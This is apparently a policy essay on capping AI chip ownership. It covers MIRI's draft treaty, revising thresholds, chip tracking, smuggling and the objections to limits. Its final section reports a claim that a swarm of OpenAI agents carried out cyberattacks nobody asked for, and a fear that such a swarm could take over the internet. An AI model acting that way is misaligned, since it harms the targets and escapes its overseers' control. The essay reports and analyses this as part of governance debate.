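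MIRI's draft agreement would allow even faster changes. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, appoints a Director-General to run the technical body for four years. Normally, the Director-General proposes changes and any Council member can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the cluster size that the agreement covers, the training thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can veto that approval.

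Thirty days is long enough for some changes to have an effect. A lower training threshold could stop a training run on the day the threshold was announced. Reducing the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to eight would take longer, because owners would have to move hardware, and the required notice period before a move would take up almost half of the thirty days. Most owners would sensibly wait to see whether the Council approved the lower limit before moving anything.

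The vetoes also favour the higher limit. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it, and the requirement does stop one country from raising the limit alone. But an unchanged limit gets weaker as algorithms improve, so a government that wanted a looser limit would only have to block every cut. The draft could instead let an emergency cut stand until both countries voted to reverse it. Governments would probably refuse, because one official could then restrict their industries indefinitely with the support of a single rival.

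Delegation can keep up with steady erosion as long as the Council members agree about the danger. It also allows a quick response to a jump, though that response may last only a month. The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could reissue an emergency change after it lapsed.

### Timetables and indexes

A law can also schedule its own revisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), which the government abandoned before companies had to comply, scheduled quarterly increases in the limit for one class of approved data-centre companies. Each company's limit in a given country was to rise from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027.

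A limit meant to prevent dangerous training would have to fall instead, and a low limit can't fall far before it covers consumer hardware. If MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents were divided by three each year, it would be 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. A high-end gaming card is about a third of an H100, so the limit would cover a single card after about three and a half years. If the limit were divided by ten each year, this would take 20 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A limit of one million H100-equivalents would take ten years to fall to 16 at the slower rate and almost five at the faster one.

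The advantage of a timetable is that no one has to vote for each cut. It handles steady erosion well if the forecast is right. But if officials plan for requirements to fall 3× a year and they fall 10× a year instead, the limit will be about eleven times too high after two years. A timetable also doesn't account for a sudden jump.

An index would follow measured progress instead of a forecast. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad range of abilities and adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a given level with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a new model matched an old one with a quarter of the training compute, a limit of 16 would fall to 4. An index could therefore respond to a jump in efficiency only after someone had trained a model with the new method and let officials test it.

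The measurements are also so noisy that a limit based on one or two models would fluctuate widely. Averaging over many models would make the index steadier but slower to respond.

### Limits relative to supply or to the best models

Some limits adjust automatically because lawmakers define them as a share of something else. For example, an American rule caps a company's chip shipments to China at half its domestic shipments. Similarly, the diffusion rule let its most trusted companies put no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half at home. These percentages would not have gone out of date as the companies grew, but they limited only where a company put its compute, not how much it had.

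A cap on each owner's share of world supply would keep one company from dominating but would still allow dangerous training. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 10% cap would have allowed two million. Total chip speed grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and similar growth would raise the cap to 5.2 million in a year. If algorithms also improved tenfold, an owner at the cap could do the equivalent of 26 times as much training as a year earlier.

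A limit tied to the largest data centre has the same problem. MIRI's limit is currently about 1/92,000 of the largest known site. If the limit stayed at that fraction and Meta's Hyperion reached its expected 3.7 million H100-equivalents, every small owner could have 40 H100-equivalents instead of 16. Such a rule makes sense only if small owners are harmless as long as large companies stay well ahead of them.

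The diffusion rule also included a limit based on what models can do. It required a licence to export the weights of some advanced models, but exempted any model trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best openly published one, presumably because there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download an equivalent. Better algorithms would lower this threshold, and better open models would raise it. An algorithmic advance like the transformer would therefore lower it without a new rule, although someone would have to calculate the new figure.

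Such a rule suits export controls better than a halt on AI development. If a company published the weights of a dangerous model, the threshold would rise to let anyone train an equally dangerous one.

### Restricting research on algorithms

The approaches described so far all adjust the limit after algorithms improve. MIRI's draft also includes rules meant to prevent such improvements. For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on a list kept by the technical body. The list would cover network design, data preparation, the training algorithm and ways of dividing the work among chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code, and both would have to give written approval before training began.

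A list of permitted methods excludes methods that no one has invented yet, so it avoids the main weakness of lists of banned chemicals. But developers would not need approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, and sixteen H100s can do that much computation in about a week. So someone could develop a new method on a small scale and use it later in a secret project.

The draft therefore also restricts research, at any scale, into better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many small sites, and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

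Even a partly effective ban on research could make a hardware limit last much longer. If it slowed progress from 10× a year to 3×, a thousandfold margin would last 6.3 years instead of three. At 1.5×, it would last 17 years. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Enforcement is plausible for the largest projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to developing frontier models. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. They could also be offered other work, as happened in the 1990s, when an international centre helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

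Smaller efforts would be much harder to find. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a completely different approach. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors see classified programmes.

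Barnett also warns that rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could automate research. Inspectors would then have to monitor existing models as well as people. MIRI's draft would allow those models to keep running, so automated research could become its most serious gap.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". American law has some precedents for it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is produced, even if a private company produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether this kind of secrecy violates freedom of speech. A ban on teaching or publishing training methods would almost certainly be challenged in court.

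A ban would also prevent some useful research. The United States regulated encryption as a military technology until 1996, which held back private companies' development of a technology people now rely on whenever they pay for something online. Exempting specific applications would help, but a better way to train a medical model is often a better way to train other models too. Officials would have to decide many such cases, and refusing would usually be the safest choice for them.

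Voluntary restraint has worked at least once, when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. AI companies have much more money at stake, so a similar agreement among them would be harder to reach and to keep.

Research restrictions are the most valuable approach against steady erosion of the limit, because they slow the erosion itself. They should also make sudden jumps rarer. If a secret group made a breakthrough, few others could use it at first, but the regulator might not learn that it needed to lower the limit.

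### Why lowering a limit is harder than raising it

When a government lowers a limit, people who bought their chips legally may be breaking the law, whereas raising a limit doesn't require anyone to give anything up. Presidents raised the main export limit on computers seven times in nine years, and hardly anyone had a financial reason to object. A regulator who needed to lower a limit on AI chips every year would face new objections each time.

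The easiest way to reduce opposition is to let existing owners keep what they have. The Montreal Protocol cut the production of new CFCs but let people keep their refrigerators. The same exemption would work badly for chips, because better algorithms make old chips more dangerous. Exempting existing chips until they wear out could add several years to the delay, and at 10× a year, each extra year requires ten times the margin.

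If existing owners have to comply, the government may owe them money. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays fair compensation. The cost would depend heavily on the level of the limit. If a cap of one million H100-equivalents were halved, each owner at the cap would be 500,000 over the new limit, an excess worth about $16 billion at 2025 prices. The bill might be smaller under MIRI's draft, because owners would keep their chips, housed at a monitored site, and use them remotely.

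Governments have agreed to give up valuable equipment before, but they owned that equipment. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed warships to be scrapped by name, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Most AI chips belong to companies, which can sue or lobby legislators.

Owners also need time to comply, and some will use that time to cheat. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their plan in which data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents come under monitoring in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but also give governments more opportunity to hide chips in secret data centres.

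The same problem starts earlier if people expect a limit. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile compute before a global ban. Private owners could do the same before any cut that exempted existing chips. If the cut covered existing chips, owners could divide their clusters beforehand. A published timetable makes this easier because everyone knows the date of the next cut.

Regulators could reduce hoarding by freezing sales and transfers on the day they announced a cut, or by counting what each owner had on an earlier date. Both methods require an up-to-date register of owners, but the register in MIRI's draft covers only clusters that already exceed the limit. If the limit fell from 16 to eight, the register would not include the newly covered owners.

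### What data would a reviser need, and who would lobby?

To set a new limit, officials would need to know how much compute recent models took to train and how well those models perform. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body could test any model from a declared training run and use the results to revise the thresholds. It would also look for new ways of using old models, since a better prompting method can improve a model's performance without further training.

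These tests would miss some of the most important evidence. If every declared model used only approved methods, the results would show little progress even while a secret group was making a lot. Officials would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect that progress. Developers would also have a reason to make their models look weaker, or to exaggerate how much compute they had used, because evidence of efficient training would lead to a lower limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a substantial safety margin until such tests become more precise.

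Officials would need figures on hardware too. The U.S. Department of Commerce would have required its approved companies to report twice a year on the chips at each facility, including any lost, damaged or resold. A regulator could use reports like these to estimate how many owners a proposed cut in the limit would affect and what compensation might cost.

Few governments have enough staff to do this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand access to frontier models, but that its evaluation unit had only 36 people. A team that size would struggle to test every important model and also track millions of chips.

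Companies would be eager to supply the missing analysis. Chip makers and cloud companies would probably argue for higher limits and offer forecasts to support them. An industry forecast was used to justify raising the export limit on computers to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002. The largest AI developers might oppose a cap on themselves but accept a low limit that mainly inconvenienced smaller rivals. Universities and small businesses would oppose lowering the limit enough to bring their servers under monitoring, and they might be as effective as the propane users who got their threshold raised eightfold.

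Groups worried about AI would lobby for lower limits, but they would have a harder case to make than owners would. An owner can tell a legislator exactly what a cut would cost, whereas the benefit is a lower risk, and experts' estimates of that risk vary widely. A formula fixed in advance would leave less to bargain over each year, though lobbyists would then argue about its input data.

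## Could authorities find and count the chips?

Officials can enforce a limit only on owners whose chips they can find, however often they revise it. Chips are easy to count at the factory but get harder to track with each sale. MIRI's draft agreement has rules covering chips from fabrication to certified destruction. Chip smuggling into China gives some idea of how such rules would work against people determined to evade them.

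### Production and sale

Scher and colleagues would start counting chips at the factory. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory these chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication to installation in a declared facility. They could use AI chips' large fast memory and circuits for matrix arithmetic to distinguish them from the phone chips made alongside them.

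Production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement. If monitoring failed altogether, the fallback would be to ban making new AI chips. A ban would sacrifice many useful services, and inspectors would still have to check that the plants had stopped.

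Most of the important chip plants are in Taiwan, which would probably be unable to sign a treaty alongside China. There is a precedent for inspections without a signature. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. China's own chip plants may be harder to monitor, because China is developing them partly to escape foreign control.

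Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Authorities therefore need more than a record of the first sale to find a chip.

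Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from everyone in this chain and comparing them with what owners declare. If a distributor sold a server that nobody declared, inspectors would know where to start asking. Even a secret government project has probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

The draft requires governments to make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, not to keep a register of individual chips, because Scher and colleagues expect few chips to remain outside the registered clusters. A full register would be better, since it would show when a buyer was approaching the limit and who would be affected if the limit were lowered. It would also be manageable. The world's entire stock of AI compute was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, fewer than the 32 million or so cold medicine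 sales a year that 17 American states were recording in 2012.

### Registers and transfers

The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. It would be due within 120 days and updated every 90 days. An owner could move chips only after 14 days' notice, and inspectors could watch. In an emergency, the owner could report the move afterwards. The draft also forbids rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring.

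The 120-day deadline conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix. In that timetable, authorities find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters of between 16 and 100 take until the second year. Most governments would therefore miss the deadline or submit a register they knew was incomplete. Rivals would struggle to tell whether a government had hidden a missing cluster or not yet found it.

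### How detection falls with size

The table combines MIRI's judgements about detection with its training times. The power figures assume 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server and leave out cooling.

| H100s at one site | How hard to find | When registered | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | day 1 | 3 hours | 130 MW |
| 10,000 | probably easy | day 1 | 28 hours | 13 MW |
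| 1,000 | unclear | day 10 | 12 days | 1.3 MW |
| 100 | difficult below this size | day 100 | 117 days | 130 kW |
| 16 | difficult | year 2 | 2 years | 20 kW |

Authorities would register a cluster of 10,000 chips or fewer at about the time its owner could finish a prohibited training run. That leaves almost no margin for better algorithms. If algorithms improved tenfold, an owner with 100 chips could finish the run in 12 days instead of 117, and authorities would register the cluster almost three months too late.

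Satellites are most useful for finding the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 chips usually has a large footprint and an electrical substation, and gives off a lot of waste heat. The biggest need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite images. An owner could bury the lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible.

Electricity data can confirm what satellite images show or point to a site they missed. The data don't show what the power is used for, so inspectors might have to visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. The method is much weaker for sites with only 1,000 chips, because many ordinary factories also use a megawatt or more.

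To find smaller clusters, investigators have to rely on records and informants. Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to domestic authorities down to about 1,000 chips, but unreliable at 100 or fewer. Informants can help find clusters of any size. A hidden data centre needs researchers, equipment suppliers and technicians to install the cooling, and any of them might talk. Small clusters are also harder to find because a cluster of sixteen chips might need only one or two people.

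### Chips that have already gone missing

CSET's interview cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Scher and colleagues put the total at between 100,000 and one million H100s, and Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. These estimates are uncertain because they rely on detected cases. American indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the true total is twice that minimum, and if 90% does, it is ten times the minimum.

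*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owned a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny. Investigators can evidently learn a lot from such records, but often only after the chips have gone.

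Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

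In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia has an interest in sharing the blame, but the claim fits Feldgoise's account of chips changing hands several times. A rule that punished sellers only for what they knew would give them little reason to find out more.

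This record is an imperfect guide to how a limit on ownership would work. American officials have been trying to keep chips out of China, whose government wants them. Under MIRI's agreement, the Chinese government would have to help find the chips. Smuggling would probably fall if it helped sincerely, but if it cheated, it would have far more ways to hide chips than smugglers have had.

### Why the number matters more than the share

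Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not just on their share of the total. Untracked chips could therefore still matter even if new ones soon vastly outnumber them.

If inspectors had found 99% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 200,000 would still have been missing. Running at 8-bit precision and half their rated speed, that many H100s could match the largest training runs of 2025 in about a month. If the world's stock then grew 2.6-fold and inspectors tracked every new chip, the missing share would fall below 0.4%. But the missing chips could still do the same training, and better algorithms would let them do more.

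How the missing chips are distributed also matters. A single site with 200,000 of them would need about 255 megawatts and would be hard to hide. The same chips could be split among 200 sites of 1,000 each. MIRI is unsure whether anyone could find sites of that size, and each could reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. If the chips were split among 12,500 sites of 16, the sites would be much harder to find, but each would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP unless the owners pooled their chips.

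### Checking location from a distance

Authorities could track a chip after its sale by having it report its position. CSET's researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location: inspection in person, by post or by video, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. They judged whether officials could verify and repeat each check, and whether it was accurate and secure. Only in-person inspection and a form of geolocation based on timed signals, or pings, met all four criteria.

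To estimate a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow down the area. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless someone copies the secret key that identifies the chip.

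CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still warns that pings have serious limitations and recommends supplementing them with inspections.

Pings are more useful for enforcing export controls than for enforcing a limit on ownership. They can show that a chip is probably in Malaysia and not in China, but not whether seventeen chips are in one room or who owns them. A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. A missing reply could still be useful if the law required owners to explain it, although inspectors would have to follow up many innocent failures.

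Some of the technology already exists. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that it helps to detect and prevent smuggling, but a customer diverting chips would have little reason to cooperate.

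Older chips would need new firmware, the built-in software that controls hardware. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security updates, but owners could refuse the updates. The researchers also doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a state. Stronger protection is years away, though less secure versions might be ready in months.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the staff put nothing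 in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. CSET's findings support Foster's view that checking location by ping is feasible, but not that it would stop most smuggling.

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The department could choose either pings or "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits need not be random, and that owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound.

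In mid-November the Act was one of three chip bills that Congress was considering adding to the defence bill it has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not released the text by the next day, so it was unclear which location checks, if any, the final bill would include.

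Even if the Act passes, it will not create a national register, because it applies only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. Most of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up inside the country, so a limit on ownership would need similar checks on domestic sales, which American companies would probably resist more strongly.

### Inspection and destruction

Inspectors can recognise a large data centre as soon as they walk in. Counting the chips takes longer, since someone has to compare serial numbers with the register. Routine visits to declared sites would cover most of this work. MIRI's draft also lets a government request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site when it has credible information.

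The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. Until then, officials could watch the site and search anyone or anything leaving it, because a hundred H100s fill only about thirteen servers, which could leave in a lorry overnight. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, which may be enough to check suspected sites with thousands of chips, but not to search hundreds of small ones.

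A more serious weakness is that the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft would be more credible if the country under suspicion had no vote.

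Owners could also cheat when they dispose of chips. If 5% of the chips at a site with 100,000 failed each year, the owner would write off 5,000 a year. If someone repaired those, they would be enough for about 300 clusters at MIRI's limit. The draft therefore requires inspectors to oversee the destruction of each chip and issue a certificate. Nobody could salvage or resell parts without permission. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, which would give owners a reason to hand them in.

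### Owners who split their holdings

An owner can stay below a limit by dividing chips among several companies, sites or relatives, as some buyers of cold medicine did to get around purchase limits. MIRI's draft forbids governments from breaking up a cluster to avoid the draft's definition. But it is harder to show that several small clusters belong to the same person.

The most direct answer is to add up chips by their true owner, the person who ultimately controls them, whatever name is on the invoice. Company registers often don't identify that person. Kondi's work on the $4.6 billion importer suggests that investigators can trace the owners of a large buyer, but doing this for every company with eight chips would be impractical. Authorities could instead require sellers to confirm the true owner before each large sale.

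Sellers could also report suspicious purchases, as American chemical companies already must. Orders from several new companies that share an address, or from a small firm with no evident need for AI hardware, would justify a closer look. Police could pose as buyers or sellers, which Scher and colleagues recommend mainly against private smugglers. Authorities would also monitor repair shops and resellers, where someone could collect chips a few at a time.

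Informants are probably the best protection against a careful owner, who can falsify records but still needs help to run the cluster. The draft forbids retaliation against informants, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. It leaves rewards optional because a foreign government might see them as paying its citizens to betray it. That objection is much weaker within one country, where a share of the value of any seized chips could be a strong incentive. A tenth of the value of sixteen H100s would be about $50,000. Rewards would also attract false reports, which inspectors would have to check before searching anyone's property.

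### Checks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China would trust the other's register, so MIRI's draft lets each run its own verification. Both would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of surveillance, or hide chips from them. The technical body would give both governments everything it learned.

Military sites are the hardest to inspect because foreign inspectors would have limited access. One possible model is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, without entering the plants. At a military data centre, inspectors could similarly count chips on the way in and measure power, heat and network traffic from outside. But a box of chips is much easier to smuggle past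 a gate than a missile, and outside measurements cannot show exactly what the chips are computing.

Sales records and informants would therefore be especially important. Foreign inspectors could check samples of a country's sales data for chips diverted to a military programme. These checks should make a secret site with tens of thousands of chips hard to sustain. They would give much less assurance about a few hundred chips on a closed base, particularly if the state made them itself.

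### Penalties

If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. But the draft allows any member to act alone, as a last resort, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The permitted actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and launching military strikes, and the Council would review them only afterwards.

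This threat might deter a large secret project, but it makes counting errors dangerous. A government could attack over a cluster that its rival had simply failed to find. The draft requires anyone who acts to state publicly what would make them stop, which may limit escalation but cannot rule it out.

National law would mostly determine the penalties for private owners. It would make sense to treat late registration as a minor offence, since many small owners will misunderstand the rule. Owners who deliberately conceal chips should at least lose them, because they could treat a fine smaller than the hardware's value as a business expense.

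### Privacy and commercial secrets

Competitors could use a register of every large cluster to work out a company's plans from its purchases, and a hostile state could use it to choose targets. Interviews, informants and searches would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping them narrow, sharing control among countries and being open about their use.

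Inspectors would have to keep what they saw confidential and report only what was relevant to the agreement. International nuclear inspectors already work under confidentiality rules, with criminal penalties for leaks. Checking samples of sales data would also expose less information than checking complete records.

These safeguards conflict with the promise to give the United States and China everything the technical body learns. Each government would see declarations from the other country's companies. The technical body could share the number of chips and their locations but withhold prices and customers' names. Each government might then suspect that the missing details concealed a violation.

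A limit on ownership alone would need less intrusive checks than a limit on training. Inspectors would need to know how many chips an owner has, where they are and how they are connected, but would not need to see the owner's code, data or models. Under MIRI's draft, they would also have to verify what the chips were doing, and that check would put the most company secrets at risk.

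## What are the arguments against limiting ownership, and what could be used instead?

Even if authorities could find every chip, many people would oppose a limit on owning them. Some of their objections are strong against a low threshold but weak against a high cap, while others are the reverse.

### The right to compute

Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in spring 2025. *Right to compute* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires government actions that restrict people's ability to privately own or lawfully use computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the test American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights. The government has to show that its goal is vital and that the restriction goes no further than the goal requires.

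The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to compute on the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. People write, publish and earn a living with computers, so a limit on hardware can also limit what they say and make. In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, calls the law a "simple but profound step". Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a similar right to their state's constitution.

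Montana's Right to Compute Act is already affecting data centres. Local officials complain that it weakens the public's power to regulate unpopular projects (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

A possession threshold would easily meet one part of the test, because preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest. BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, gives public safety as an example. An earlier version of the Montana bill accepted only interests in public health or safety. The final text dropped that restriction, so a government could also cite national security.

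Showing that a particular number is "demonstrably necessary" would be much harder. MIRI's researchers admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and a judge would want to know why the limit was 16 chips and not 64. A ban on private clusters above 16 H100s would therefore probably fail. A duty to register large clusters would probably pass, since it takes nothing from the owner. The ruling on a high cap is harder to predict. The cap would affect very few owners, but they could argue that monitoring their chips would achieve the same goal with less interference.

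Montana's test applies only to state and local rules, because federal law overrides state law. The act also protects only lawful uses, so it would not protect a training run that Congress had banned. Owners challenging a federal limit would have to rely on the US Constitution. Right-to-compute laws therefore mainly hinder states that want to act before Congress does.

### Who would be left with the chips?

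A low threshold might leave powerful AI in the hands of governments and the largest companies, since they can most easily afford licences and inspections. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political commentator Dave Karpf (2026) raises a related worry about industry plans to slow AI down, asking whether AI companies should "be permitted to police and regulate" themselves. He points out that Dario Amodei, who wants to slow the industry, runs the company that is winning the race, and he thinks society should "stop entrusting him with so much power". The same worry would apply to an ownership limit that the biggest owners helped to write.

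Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips, monitors training and tracks researchers, but they argue that unrestricted development is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control of the most powerful technology in history would rest with "perhaps 1-10 individuals". A halt would give society time to set up institutions to prevent that.

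This reply is a good defence of a halt but a weak defence of a low threshold alone, because a rule that merely required small owners to register would not stop a large company from building superintelligence. The reply also depends on two claims, that superintelligence is near and that its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either claim has less reason to accept new government powers now.

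A high cap would limit the companies more directly. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a cap of one million would have required at least twenty owners. Google would have had to give up about four million. But a developer could still rent from several owners unless the law counted rented chips, and the government that set the cap would probably exempt itself.

A high cap therefore addresses the objection about companies but not the one about governments. As a partial remedy for chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring several approvers to agree to any change to the rules the chips enforce. A single government could not then rewrite the rules to suit itself. This would protect countries from one another better than it would protect citizens from their own government.

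### Is hardware a good measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support fixed thresholds. Small models often outperform older, larger ones, and developers can improve a finished model using little compute.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* concedes much of this. It adds that people don't agree on how to measure training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Two regulators could therefore give different totals for the same model.

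The article still defends compute as a first filter. Officials can check how much compute a model used after it is trained, and because large amounts are expensive, a threshold exempts most small companies and academics. Dangerous models below the threshold are a real problem, but a harmless model above it only gets some extra scrutiny.

Counting hardware avoids the dispute over how to measure a training run, because inspectors can count chips. But the count is an even rougher sign of danger than training compute. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a cap than against a register, because a mistaken register entry means some paperwork for the owner, while a mistaken cap takes away hardware worth millions.

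Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes the broader objection that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary networked computing, so controlling it would mean controlling computing in general. That is not yet true of the most capable models, which developers train on large clusters of specialised chips. But it would become true if algorithms improved so much that the limit had to cover consumer hardware.

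### Lost benefits

If AI is delayed, it will come too late to help some people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is right about AI, a halt of several decades could lead to many millions of deaths that AI could have prevented.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these sacrifices. A critic who put the chance at one in ten thousand could reasonably reject a halt but still accept a register, which is far less burdensome.

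People who disagree about whether a limit is worth its drawbacks mostly disagree about the size of the risk. A high cap falls between no limit and a strict one. Owners could sell any chips they held above the cap to hospitals, universities or smaller companies. The main loss would be the largest training runs, which may produce both the greatest benefits and the greatest dangers.

### The dispute over pacing, September to November 2026

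Rivalry with China is the objection that has mattered most in American politics. It dominated an argument in late 2026 about "pacing" AI, which means controlling how fast AI advances without stopping it. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

Amodei took up the idea in an essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also cited a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for, and he feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

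His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him.

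President Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no details. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies considered the industry's concerns overblown or self-serving, and that Congress was divided.

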